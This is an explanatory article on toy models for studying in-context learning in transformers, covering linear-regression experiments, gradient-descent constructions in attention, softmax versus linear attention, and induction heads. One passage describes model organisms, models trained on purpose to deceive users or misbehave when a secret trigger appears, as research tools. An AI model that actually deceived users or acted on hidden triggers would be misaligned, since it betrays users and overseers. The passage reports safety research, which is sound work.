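# Toy Models of Large Language Models: Studying In-Context Learning and Other Behaviours at Small Scale

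## What are toy models and in-context learning?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Suppose a prompt contains a few pairs made by an invented rule, such as "ketbas = basket" and "denwoo = wooden", and ends with an unfinished pair, "terwin =". A capable model continues with "winter", even though the prompt doesn't include the rule, which is to cut the word in two and swap the halves. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means using information or examples in the prompt to do a task, with no change to the model's weights. To find out how it works, many researchers have built toy models, which are networks or datasets (or both) deliberately simplified to isolate one behaviour of a larger system.

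The word puzzle comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that drew attention to in-context learning. It introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, and tested it on five kinds of distorted words. With only an instruction in plain English, GPT-3 restored 3.7% of the words with cycled letters. It restored 21.7% with one example and 37.9% with a hundred. For words with a random punctuation mark or space between the letters, the three scores were 8.3%, 45.4% and 67.2%. GPT-3 restored fewer than 1% of reversed words with any of the three prompts.

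The rise in scores suggests that the examples help, but it is less clear how. GPT-3 may have learned a new rule from the prompt, or the examples may only have pointed to a skill it already had from training. Brown and colleagues left this question open, and they could not easily have settled it. They thought the scrambled words were unlikely to appear in the training text but could not be certain. A bug had also left some known overlaps between the training text and the test sets, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

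Newer tests do more to exclude prior knowledge. For *CL-bench* (2026), experts wrote contexts full of new or very obscure material, and a model without those contexts solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. *ICLWorld* (2026) has 160 tasks, each in three versions that share a goal but have different, often counterintuitive rules, so a model that lacks the rule can only guess.

The opposite of in-context learning is in-weights learning, in which a model answers from associations that training has stored in its weights. For example, a model uses in-weights learning when it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Most real prompts involve both. In the word puzzle, the rule comes from the context, but the fact that "winter" is an English word comes from the weights.

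An experimenter who controls the training data can separate a model's use of its context from its use of information stored in its weights. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, trained small models on sequences of items and labels. In one version, every class of item kept the same label throughout training and the context held no useful information, so the answer had to come from the weights. In the other, they drew new classes and labels for every sequence, so stored associations were no help. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) takes the second design about as far as it can go by using a new synthetic language for every training sequence, so the model can improve its predictions only by working out the language from the tokens so far. *Dual Process Learning* (2024) uses a stricter test, which replaces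 the vector that represents a word with a random one and checks whether the model still completes the task. If it does, the model can't be relying on anything it stored about that word during training.

For some years, in-context learning seemed to require a large model. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million parameters up to the full GPT-3, and found that examples in the prompt often helped larger models more. But in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues produced in-context learning with a small synthetic dataset, both in transformers (the network design behind most language models) and in LSTMs, an older design. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) tied many abilities to scale but acknowledged that smaller models might gain them with better data or architectures.

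Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, tested the data half of that idea. They filtered a large text corpus down to a vocabulary of about 21,000 words from speech addressed to children, then trained models of 1 million to 165 million parameters on the filtered text. On eight tasks restricted to the same vocabulary, the largest model averaged 0.64, compared with 0.62 for Pythia 1B, an open model six times its size, and 0.45 for random guessing. On the unrestricted tasks, it averaged 0.56 and Pythia 0.61. The prompts contained no worked examples, so the result is more about doing tasks without further training than about learning a new rule. Still, it suggests that large models use much of their size to cover the breadth of ordinary text, and that modeling a narrower range of text takes a smaller network.

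### The parts of a transformer

Before a transformer reads text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 of a word. The word puzzles are harder than they look because the model receives tokens rather than letters and has to take them apart. In a toy experiment, tokens need not be language; the items in Chan and colleagues' experiments were lists of 64 numbers.

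At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is one half, and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss. This objective contains no explicit reference to tasks or examples, which is why in-context learning surprised people and needs an explanation.

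*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the network's interior in terms that much later work has adopted. Each token enters as a vector called its embedding. The embedding is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every component adds its output. The components are arranged in layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). After the last layer, a final step turns the residual stream into probabilities for the next token.

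An attention head decides which earlier positions to read and copies information from them. It multiplies the residual stream at each position by three weight matrices to get three vectors:

- the query, which represents what the current position is looking for;
- the key, which represents what a position has on offer;
- the value, which is the content the head will copy if it reads that position.

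The head takes the dot product of the current position's query q with the key k of every position up to and including the current one. It converts these scores into weights that add up to one, so that position j gets the weight exp(q·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ). The head sums the values using these weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Separate weight matrices determine where a head reads and what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately.

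The MLP, by contrast, transforms each position separately. Only attention moves information from one token to another, so any explanation of in-context learning has to involve attention. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers. It can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but its prediction depends only on the current token, so examples earlier in the prompt cannot affect it. In transformers with two layers of attention, they found induction heads, which look up an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next.

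Researchers could in principle study all this in finished models. Many developers publish their weights, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that an experimenter who runs the training can record every weight, activation and gradient. In their view, neural networks are hard to understand because they are complex, not because anything in them is hidden. But with a finished model, someone else has already chosen how it was trained. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how models learn facts about categories, began with open models. The results suggested that the training data mattered, but the data were so mixed that other explanations remained possible. *LECAT* then trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on simple stories, with statements about invented categories inserted at fixed intervals (that "valins" are poor, for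 instance). Training from scratch starts with random weights, so whatever the model associates with valins must come from those insertions.

### What makes a model a toy

The term comes from physics. Iron stops being a magnet above a certain temperature, and the standard toy model of this change, the Ising model, leaves out nearly everything about iron. It has a grid of atoms, each pointing up or down. Neighbouring atoms tend to line up, and heat disturbs this. In two or three dimensions, this is enough to produce an abrupt change from order to disorder, but on a single line of atoms the transition disappears. Ernst Ising, who solved the one-dimensional case in the 1920s, wrongly inferred that the same would be true in three dimensions. A toy model can be too simple for the thing it is meant to explain, and this may not be obvious from the model alone.

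Ziming Liu's *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (February 2026) adapts the idea to AI. Physicists can simplify their model, but their data come from nature. In machine learning, the experimenter can design the data too, so Liu splits "model" into network and data. Each can be simple or complex, which gives four regimes.

- **Simple data, simple network.** Most mathematical theory is here, because proofs need strong assumptions on both sides. One example is the work of Ekin Akyürek and colleagues, described in MIT News' *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, on transformers that solve linear regression problems from examples in the prompt.
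- **Simple data, complex network.** Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's series on the "physics" of language models takes realistic language-model designs and trains them on artificial tasks, each built to measure one skill. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, calls this a synthetic playground.
- **Complex data, simple network.** Liu compares this to traditional science, where a simple model has to account for messy observations. The attention-only transformers of Elhage and colleagues fit here, since they have two layers at most but learn from real text.
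- **Complex data, complex network.** This is mainstream AI, GPT-3 and its successors included.

Liu counts everything outside the last regime as a toy model. That definition is broad, and it needs the condition given at the start of this section, that someone made the simplification in order to isolate a behaviour. The borders are also not sharp. The filtered English of Muckatira and colleagues is simpler than web text but far richer than a regression problem, and Liu himself treats simplicity as a matter of degree.

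Some researchers use the term more loosely still. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) apply it to existing models of 4 billion parameters that they finetuned (trained further) on an easily measured behaviour, such as putting the final answer in a box. After training on boxed answers to mathematics questions alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to other questions. This rose to 94.5% when a sentence stating the policy came before each training answer. An irrelevant sentence in the same place also raised it, to 62.5%, and they have no explanation for that. Only the behaviour is a toy here, and it is hard to say how much the network's earlier training contributes to the unexplained result.

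### Proxy models, small products and model organisms

Three other kinds of model are easy to confuse with toy models, partly because they are often small too. One is the proxy model, which *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model trained by the original recipe with far less compute, often by orders of magnitude. Developers use proxies to predict how the full-size run will turn out. In one case the paper cites, proxies with a thousandth of the compute accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model. The main risk is to external validity, because the result may not hold at the larger scale. Toy models share that risk and usually carry a second, to construct validity, because their artificial tasks may not measure what the researcher wants to study.

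A toy model is sometimes a safer guide than a proxy, as Allen-Zhu's tests of Canon layers show. These layers are small additions to a language model that mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. In the synthetic playground, they clearly improved models with under 100 million parameters. Runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of real text, in effect proxies for larger runs, mostly failed to show a difference. Runs on one to two trillion tokens then matched the playground result. At 8 billion parameters, Canon layers reduced the training tokens needed for the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 30%. The toy models correctly showed that Canon layers help, but only the large runs could show how many tokens they save.

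Small language models differ from toy models because people build them to be used. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) describes small language models as designed for efficient language processing, and they succeed if they do their job with few resources. A transformer that can only fit straight lines can still be a good toy model, even though it would be useless as a product.

Model organisms are models that researchers train on purpose to show a fault, such as deceiving the user or misbehaving when a secret trigger appears. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 proposal from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, argued for using them in AI safety research, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares them to laboratory mice with induced diseases. They differ from toy models in how they treat realism. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in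 *How to train your model organism*, argue that a good organism should keep the abilities and natural-sounding output of the model it started from. They checked 80 published organisms that follow a hidden rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car. Relative to the original model, these scored 85.7% on chat quality but only 46.7% on the naturalness of their written reasoning. Wang and colleagues regard this as damage, and it can distort tests of the tools meant to find the fault. Builders of toy models deliberately remove general abilities, because each one that remains is another possible cause of the network's behaviour.

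### What the simplification buys, and what it costs

In a toy model study, the researcher has complete knowledge of the data and complete access to the network. Because the researcher has generated every training sequence, there is no doubt about whether the model has already seen something like the test tasks, as there was with GPT-3's word puzzles. But it is uncertain whether the results apply to large models. Liu gives the usual complaint in two parts: what works in the toy model may not work in the real one, and if it does, it may do so for a different reason. He proposes moving from one to the other in small steps and watching for the point where the behaviour changes.

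Chan and colleagues studied how a model generalizes from the information it has been given. Suppose a red circle and a red square are both labelled "dax", a blue square is labelled "wug", and the task is to label a blue circle. If colour determines the label, the answer is "wug". If overall resemblance does, both labels fit equally well, because the blue circle shares one feature with the red circle and one with the blue square. Chan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial items like these. The models followed the rule every time when they had learned the information in training and stored it in their weights, but went entirely by resemblance when the information was in the prompt.

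Given similar examples in its prompt, a language model with 70 billion parameters partly followed the rule, unlike the toy model, which went by resemblance. A 7-billion-parameter model followed it less, and one with a billion behaved much like the transformers trained from scratch. Giving the toy model more layers and attention heads did not stop it from going by resemblance, but training it on sequences that could only be solved by finding the rule did. The researchers concluded that ordinary language probably contains a good deal of rule-like structure, which only the larger models pick up. The toy experiment shows that such data can produce the effect, but not that it did so in the 70-billion-parameter model, whose training data the researchers could not vary.

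## How does a small transformer fit a function from its prompt?

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) studies in-context learning with numbers in place of words. Each prompt lists inputs and outputs of a function f, in the order x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, and ends with a new input whose output the model has to predict. Every prompt uses a newly sampled function, so the model cannot have stored the answer in its weights.

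In the main experiment the functions are linear. Each input x is a list of 20 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, each function is defined by a list w of 20 coefficients drawn the same way, and the output is the dot product w·x. Recovering w from examples is called linear regression. The usual method, least squares, chooses the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples. With fewer than 20 examples, many choices fit perfectly, and the version used here picks the one whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. No method has a lower average error on this problem, so Garg and colleagues could compare their network with the best possible result.

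The network was a 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 design, with 8 attention heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters. It started from random weights and was not trained on any text. A learned linear map turned each input or output into a vector for the residual stream. The network predicted an output after every example in the prompt and was trained to minimize the squared error. Training ran for 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, about 32 million functions in all, and took 7 hours on one graphics card. The first prompts were easier because they used only 5 of the 20 input numbers. Without this gradual start, the loss on 50-dimensional inputs barely changed in 500,000 steps.

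The trained transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. Least squares reaches zero error after 20 examples. With fewer than 20, the two methods' errors fell at a similar rate. Simpler methods, such as averaging the outputs of the three nearest example inputs, did far worse.

The network learned a procedure that works on functions not in its training data, rather than memorizing its 32 million training functions and looking up the closest one. Garg and colleagues calculated that even a perfect lookup would leave an error of about 0.2, hundreds of times what they measured. They also trained a model on only 10,000 distinct functions. Lookup would then give an error of about 0.5, but this model did almost as well as the original.

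### Changed inputs and harder functions

A procedure that works on new functions might still depend on the kind of inputs seen in training, so Garg and colleagues changed the prompts without retraining the model. In one test, all the example inputs shared one pattern of plus and minus signs, while the query could have any pattern. Methods that rely on nearby examples do much worse on such prompts, but the transformer's error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004. In another test, they drew the inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace, where 10 examples are enough to determine the answer. The error was 0.036 after 10 examples and 0.0014 after 20, so the model could use the simpler structure even though it had not seen such prompts in training.

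Other changes did more damage. When the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, the transformer kept up with least squares for 10 examples and then stopped improving. The size of the numbers also mattered, and it mattered which numbers changed. These are the errors after 40 examples:

| Scaling factor | Coefficients scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
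| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

When tested with random noise added to the example outputs, the transformer behaved like ordinary least squares, the method it had learned from noiseless training data and that suited such data. Its error even rose near 20 examples, which is typical of ordinary least squares. The best method for noisy data is a modified least squares that keeps the coefficients small.

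Garg and colleagues then trained new transformers on three harder classes of function, again with 20-dimensional inputs.

- **Sparse linear functions** use only 3 of the 20 inputs. A method called Lasso exploits this by favouring coefficients of zero. After 10 examples the transformer's error was 0.09 and Lasso's 0.08.
- **Decision trees** ask up to four yes-or-no questions in turn, each about the sign of one input, and return a value that depends on the answers. After 100 examples the transformer's error was 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a widely used tree-fitting program. Telling XGBoost that only the signs mattered lowered its error to 0.31.
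- **Two-layer neural networks** with 100 hidden units are themselves functions that someone would normally fit by training. After 100 examples the transformer's error was 0.17, the same as for a new network of that shape trained on those examples.

The decision-tree result is less impressive than it looks because the transformer had trained on millions of trees from exactly the family in the test, whereas XGBoost is a general tool and saw 100 examples. Still, the transformer produced its answer in a single pass, without changing its weights, on a problem for which Garg and colleagues knew of no good standard algorithm. The transformer trained on two-layer networks could also fit linear functions, which were not in its training, with an error of 0.01 after 100 examples.

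### Comparing the network with textbook methods

These experiments show what the transformer can do, but not how it does it. Least squares has an exact formula, and several step-by-step methods also approach the same answer. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) tried to identify the transformer's method by measuring how closely its predictions matched those of textbook algorithms on identical prompts, whether or not the predictions were correct.

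The main network had 16 layers and worked on 8-dimensional inputs. Its predictions closely matched those of least squares for almost any number of examples, and were considerably further from those of nearest neighbours or a single step of gradient descent. (Gradient descent lowers a loss in small steps, as training does.) With fewer than 8 examples, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data, and the network's predictions matched those of the shortest one, which is the one least squares gives.

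With noise in the training data, the best method is ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of w. Its solution is

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the example inputs, y holds the outputs and I is the identity matrix. If the noise has variance σ² and the coefficients have variance τ², the ideal penalty is λ = σ²/τ². Ridge regression with this penalty is the Bayes predictor, the best possible predictor given these assumptions about how the data arose. Akyürek and colleagues varied both variances, and in every case the penalty that best described the network was the ideal one. Nobody had told the network the noise level, so it must have picked this up in training.

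The method a network matched depended on its depth. A one-layer transformer was closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, even when the data had no noise, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Shallow networks seem to use a cruder method because they lack the capacity for the better one.

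Different calculations can produce the same outputs, however, so matching outputs cannot identify the algorithm a model uses. Akyürek and colleagues therefore used probes, which are small separate networks trained to predict a chosen quantity from another network's internal vectors. In a model trained on 4-dimensional problems, they looked for Xᵀy, the sum of each input multiplied by its output, and for the least-squares solution for w. The probes could recover Xᵀy from about layer 7 and w from about layer 12, which matches the order needed to calculate w from Xᵀy. As a control, they probed a transformer trained with the same w in every prompt, which could make predictions without inferring w from the examples. The probes did much worse there, so their success on the original model was not due to the probes alone.

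This evidence is suggestive, and Akyürek and colleagues call it preliminary. Both gradient descent and the exact formula use Xᵀy, so finding it in the network does not favour either method. The researchers had also proved, by writing down suitable weights, that a transformer can carry out one step of gradient descent or update a ridge solution one example at a time. But those constructions store their results in a form that a linear probe could read, and nonlinear probes worked better on the trained network. The trained networks also made ridge-like predictions with fewer internal dimensions than the ridge construction seemed to need. For both reasons, they were probably not using that construction.

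### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) presents a construction simple enough to look for in a transformer's weights. Its one change to the transformer is to remove the softmax, which converts attention scores into positive weights that add up to one. Without the softmax, the head multiplies each value by its raw score, which is called linear attention.

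Suppose the prompt has N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a query input x_q. The prediction for any input x is w·x, and the loss is half the mean squared error on the examples:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

The gradient of the loss, which gives its slope in each direction, is

∇L(w) = (1/N) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ.

Starting from w = 0, one step of size η in the opposite direction gives

w₁ = −η∇L(0) = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

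The prediction for the query is therefore

w₁·x_q = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q).

A linear attention head receives one vector per example, containing both xᵢ and yᵢ. Its key matrix can keep only xᵢ, its value matrix only yᵢ, and its query matrix only x_q. The head then multiplies each value by the dot product of its key and the query and adds the results, which gives Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x_q). If the output matrix multiplies this sum by η/N, the result exactly equals the prediction after one gradient step.

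If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the errors at w = 0 are −2 and −4, so the gradient is ½(−2·1 − 4·2) = −5. With a step size of 0.4, one step takes w to 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the prediction for a query of 3 is 2 × 3 = 6. The attention head gets the same prediction without calculating w, by computing 0.4/2 × (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 0.2 × 30 = 6.

Each additional layer takes another step. In Von Oswald and colleagues' construction, each layer also updates the examples by subtracting from each yᵢ the part that the current w already explains, so the next layer fits what is left. With a step size of 0.2 in the same example, the first layer predicts 3 and leaves outputs of 1 and 2 to fit. The second layer adds 1.5 and the third adds 0.75, so the prediction rises from 3 to 4.5 to 5.25, approaching 6.

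A step size of 0.4 reached the right coefficient in one step because it is ideal for these inputs. The curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its slope changes, is the mean of the squared inputs, here (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5, and the ideal step is 1/2.5 = 0.4. A trained layer has to use the same step for every prompt. If both examples were (1, 2), the head would predict 2.4 for a query of 3, although the answer is still 6. If all the inputs were doubled, so that the examples were (2, 4) and (4, 8) and the query was 6, the head would predict 48, although the answer is 12. Doubling the coefficient instead causes no such problem, because it doubles both the prediction and the answer. Garg and colleagues' much larger network had the same weakness, predicting well with scaled coefficients and badly with scaled inputs. A procedure tuned to inputs of a typical size would be expected to behave this way,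 though this does not prove that the network used the same method.

### What training finds

A construction only shows that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples of 10-dimensional inputs. They compared it with one step of gradient descent, using the best step size they could find. Over 10,000 new tasks, the two methods' predictions were nearly identical and responded in nearly the same way to changes in the query.

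The trained matrices also looked the same as the constructed ones after a correction for scale, which doesn't affect the layer's output. A layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. When the inputs were larger than in training, the trained layer and gradient descent got worse together. When the researchers applied the layer repeatedly, with its updates damped, its loss fell over 50 steps exactly as gradient descent's did. These results are much stronger evidence than a match in accuracy. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, later proved that one step of gradient descent achieves the lowest possible loss for one such layer on linear regression data.

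With more layers, the plain version of the claim fails. Trained networks with two or five layers of linear attention did better than two or five steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them with a variant they called GD++, which also changes the inputs at every layer:

x ← x − γXXᵀx.

The example inputs are the columns of X, and γ is a number learned in training. The change shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which helps because a single step size cannot suit both steep and shallow directions. A curvature of λ in some direction becomes λ(1 − γλ)². For prompts with 25 examples, the curvatures ranged from about 0.1 to 7.7, and the trained network's γ was 0.099. By this formula, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest drops from about 80 to about 16, so one step makes more even progress across directions.

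Another account is preconditioned gradient descent, w ← w − A∇L(w), where a matrix A replaces the step size and allows a different step in each direction. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis on the theory of these models, credits Ahn and colleagues with showing that a linear transformer at its optimum takes a preconditioned step, with A reflecting the typical spread of the inputs. A is the same for every prompt, unlike the correction in GD++, which depends on the inputs in the current prompt. Ott also studied two layers with shared weights on 2-dimensional problems. With fewer than 15 examples, the best weights only rescale the gradient. With 15 or more, they also rotate it, so even a network this small can have an optimum that is hard to recognize as a textbook method.

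In *Transformers learn higher-order optimization methods for in-context learning*, Fu, Chen and colleagues argue that transformers learn methods that use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Newton's method, for example, divides the slope by the curvature (in several dimensions, it multiplies by the inverse of a matrix) and solves a least-squares problem in one step. In the example with two points, a gradient step of 0.4 is also a Newton step, so gradient descent and Newton's method predict the same result. Their predictions differ when directions have different curvatures, but even then the two accounts are not fully distinct. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that GD++ resembles the first terms of a series for the inverse matrix that least squares requires.

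The claim that "transformers learn by gradient descent" is accurate for one trained layer of linear attention, and roughly right for a few layers if gradient descent includes corrections for curvature. The evidence from weights gets weaker with depth. For the five-layer network, averaging the trained and constructed weights usually raised the loss, and von Oswald and colleagues had to rely mainly on similarities in behaviour. They conjectured that language models learn from context in a similar way, but they tested only small networks on simple regression.

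The construction also assumes that each input arrives in the same vector as its output, but in Garg and colleagues' prompts, as in text, they occupy separate positions. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separated data and found that it matched one gradient step, not two. The first layer became sensitive to the neighbouring position just before the network's performance jumped. They concluded that the first layer copies each input and its output into one vector, and the second layer takes the gradient step. This worked only when the first layer had softmax.

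### Solving linear attention exactly

Linear attention is simple enough that researchers can calculate how well it will learn without running an experiment. Lu and colleagues developed a theory for this in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, and the Kempner Institute's *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* introduces it to a wider audience. The theory's main simplification is to combine the network's weight matrices into one matrix, Γ. A second matrix, H, contains the query and sums over the examples in the prompt. The model multiplies each entry of Γ by the matching entry of H and adds the products to get its prediction.

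In the example with two points, the relevant entry of H is 3 × (1·2 + 2·4)/2 = 15, the matching entry of Γ is 0.4, and their product is again 6. The prediction is linear in Γ, so training the network is itself a regression problem with an exact solution. That solution still depends on random training prompts. To handle this, Lu and colleagues let the dimension and the number of examples per prompt grow together in a fixed ratio. The random fluctuations then average out, leaving a formula for the error on new prompts.

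*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) starts from a similar single layer and describes its training with three main quantities: the number of different tasks in training, the length of the context and the dimension of the inputs. With a formula in these terms, a researcher can vary one quantity while holding the others fixed, with no uncertainty about whether training has finished. But the formula applies to a layer without softmax, and most language models have softmax.

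### What changes with softmax

A softmax head returns a weighted average of its values. In the running example, the scores are 1·3 = 3 and 2·3 = 6, which softmax turns into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. The average of the outputs 2 and 4 is then about 3.9. This average cannot exceed 4, however large the query, but the right answer for a query of 3 is 6. The output matrix can rescale the result, but only by the same factor for every prompt.

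Von Oswald and colleagues found that one layer with a single softmax head could not match a step of gradient descent, but adding a second head helped a great deal. When a score s is small, exp(s) is close to 1 + s. The s term acts as linear attention, while the 1 adds a share of every output regardless of the query. Two heads can cancel this unwanted term if one subtracts what the other adds, and the trained weights nearly did this. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) reports the same pattern in networks with several softmax heads. Training from random weights consistently led to output weights that summed to zero across heads, which removed the unwanted term and left an approximate gradient step.

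With enough examples, the difference can disappear. Barnfield, Sen and Sur (2026), in *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning*, prove that for normally distributed inputs and an unlimited context, a softmax head can make the same predictions as a linear one. In one dimension, if the inputs have mean zero and variance σ², weighting each input x by exp(ax) moves their average to aσ². Since a is proportional to the query, the prediction is too. This doesn't work with only two examples, because their weighted average must lie between them, but a long list of normally distributed inputs includes some very large ones.

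Normally distributed inputs are therefore a special case that is convenient for the theory. In *Softmax Attention on Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), the data come from two overlapping normal distributions. One layer with two softmax heads can achieve the lowest possible error. A network of linear attention layers cannot, however many heads it has, because its prediction is always a linear function of the query and the best predictor for this task is nonlinear. Duranthon and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Advantage of SoftMax Attention*, find a similar gap in a task where the answer depends on a single position in the sequence.

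*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes the underlying difference, which is that a softmax head can compute a different summary of the context for each query, while a linear head computes one summary and uses it for all of them. In the derivation above, that summary is Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. It contains all the information from the examples that is needed for one gradient step, but it doesn't show which example was most relevant to the query.

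### Examples that depend on one another

In all the regression experiments above, the examples in a prompt are independent draws, but neighbouring words and sentences in text are related. In *Sequential Correlations Change In-Context Learning*, Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) extended the solvable model to inputs that resemble their neighbours in the prompt, and compared its predictions with trained linear and softmax networks.

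If the examples are correlated with one another but not with the query, a prompt of length ℓ is worth only as much as an independent prompt of length

ℓ_eff = ℓ(1 + ρ)/(k₂ + ρ).

Here ρ is the variance of the noise in the outputs, and k₂ measures how much the examples overlap. k₂ is the sum of an example's squared correlations with every example in the prompt, including itself, averaged over all the examples. It equals 1 when the examples are independent. With k₂ = 3 and ρ = 1, a prompt of 100 examples is as useful as 50 independent ones. Without noise, it is only as useful as 33. The formula holds when correlations fade over a distance much shorter than the prompt, but the theory can break down when they persist across much of it.

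Correlation between the query and the examples, by contrast, lowers the error, because examples that resemble the query are more informative about its answer. Letey and colleagues found that this correlation helped linear attention modestly and softmax attention much more. They suggest that softmax can concentrate on the most informative examples for each query, but their theory covers only linear attention and does not explain the size of softmax's larger gain.

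## How does a small model continue a pattern it has seen once?

When von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and outputs at separate positions, the first layer of their transformer copied each pair into one vector and the second layer did the calculation. A year earlier, Elhage and colleagues had found a similar split between layers in transformers trained on ordinary text. This split lets a model continue a pattern that has occurred only once, so that after "A B C A" it predicts B. To find out what this requires, Elhage and colleagues removed the MLPs and compared networks with zero, one and two layers of attention.

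### What each layer adds

A network with no layers can at best reproduce how often each pair of neighbouring tokens, or bigram, occurs in the training text.

One layer of attention adds what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which link a token somewhere earlier in the text, the current token, and the next one. For example, if "Israel" has appeared and the current token is "K", a head can raise the probability of "nes", continuing the word "Knesset". In a one-layer network, the weights of each head multiply out into tables with a row and a column for each token, so the researchers could look up these associations directly. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one such table has 2.5 billion entries, and they searched it for the largest entries.

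The tables also explained some odd errors. A head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The current token ("in" or "at") affects how much the head attends to "keep", but the tokens it promotes depend only on "keep", so it promotes both "mind" and "bay" in either case.

In one of these networks, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied, meaning they raised the probability of whatever token they read. This is a crude form of in-context learning, because a name that has appeared once becomes more likely to appear again. But these heads rely on statistics from training to determine where the name fits. If a story introduces someone called Zorv Quil, a one-layer network can make "Quil" more likely in general, but it cannot use the fact that "Quil" came straight after "Zorv".

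### The induction circuit, step by step

To continue "A B C A" with B, a head at the final A has to attend to the position of B, because B followed A last time. In a standard one-layer network, the key at that position contains information about B and its location, but not about the token before it. The head could instead match the final A with the first A, but the value there contains only A, so the head would copy the wrong token. It could also learn to attend to the token two places back, but this would fail if the gap between the two A's changed.

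A second layer solves the problem because the first layer can add the missing information to B's position. The two heads form a circuit, a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

| | First-layer head, at B | Second-layer head, at the final A |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The position just before this one | Any position with the mark "preceded by A" |
| Matching key | The location of the first A | The mark "preceded by A", at B |
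| Value | The token A | The token B |
| Result | B's position gains the mark "preceded by A" | B becomes more likely as the next token |

The first head does the same at every position, so C gets the mark "preceded by B" and the final A gets "preceded by C". Only B's mark matches the second head's query. If that match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, softmax gives B's position exp(5)/(exp(5) + 3), or 98% of the weight. The second head can still copy the token B because the first head added its mark to the residual stream without erasing what was already there. The second head is called the induction head, though it depends entirely on the first.

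This procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are. Elhage and colleagues tested this on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary text is useless. The induction heads still read the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence. When the current token had not occurred before, they read a special token at the start of the text and did nothing. The weights were also consistent with this account. The part of each induction head that compares queries with keys favoured identical tokens, and the part that writes the output favoured the token the head had read.

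The trained circuit is more complicated than the table shows. Elhage and colleagues later corrected a software bug in their analysis and found that two of the induction heads also used a first-layer head that reads the last several tokens. In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, measured how much the simple account leaves out. Scherlis replaced each head's attention with an idealized version and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. Reading exactly the previous token recovered 99% of the first head's contribution. For the induction head, the simple matching rule recovered about 65%, and adding a match on the last two tokens recovered another 10%.

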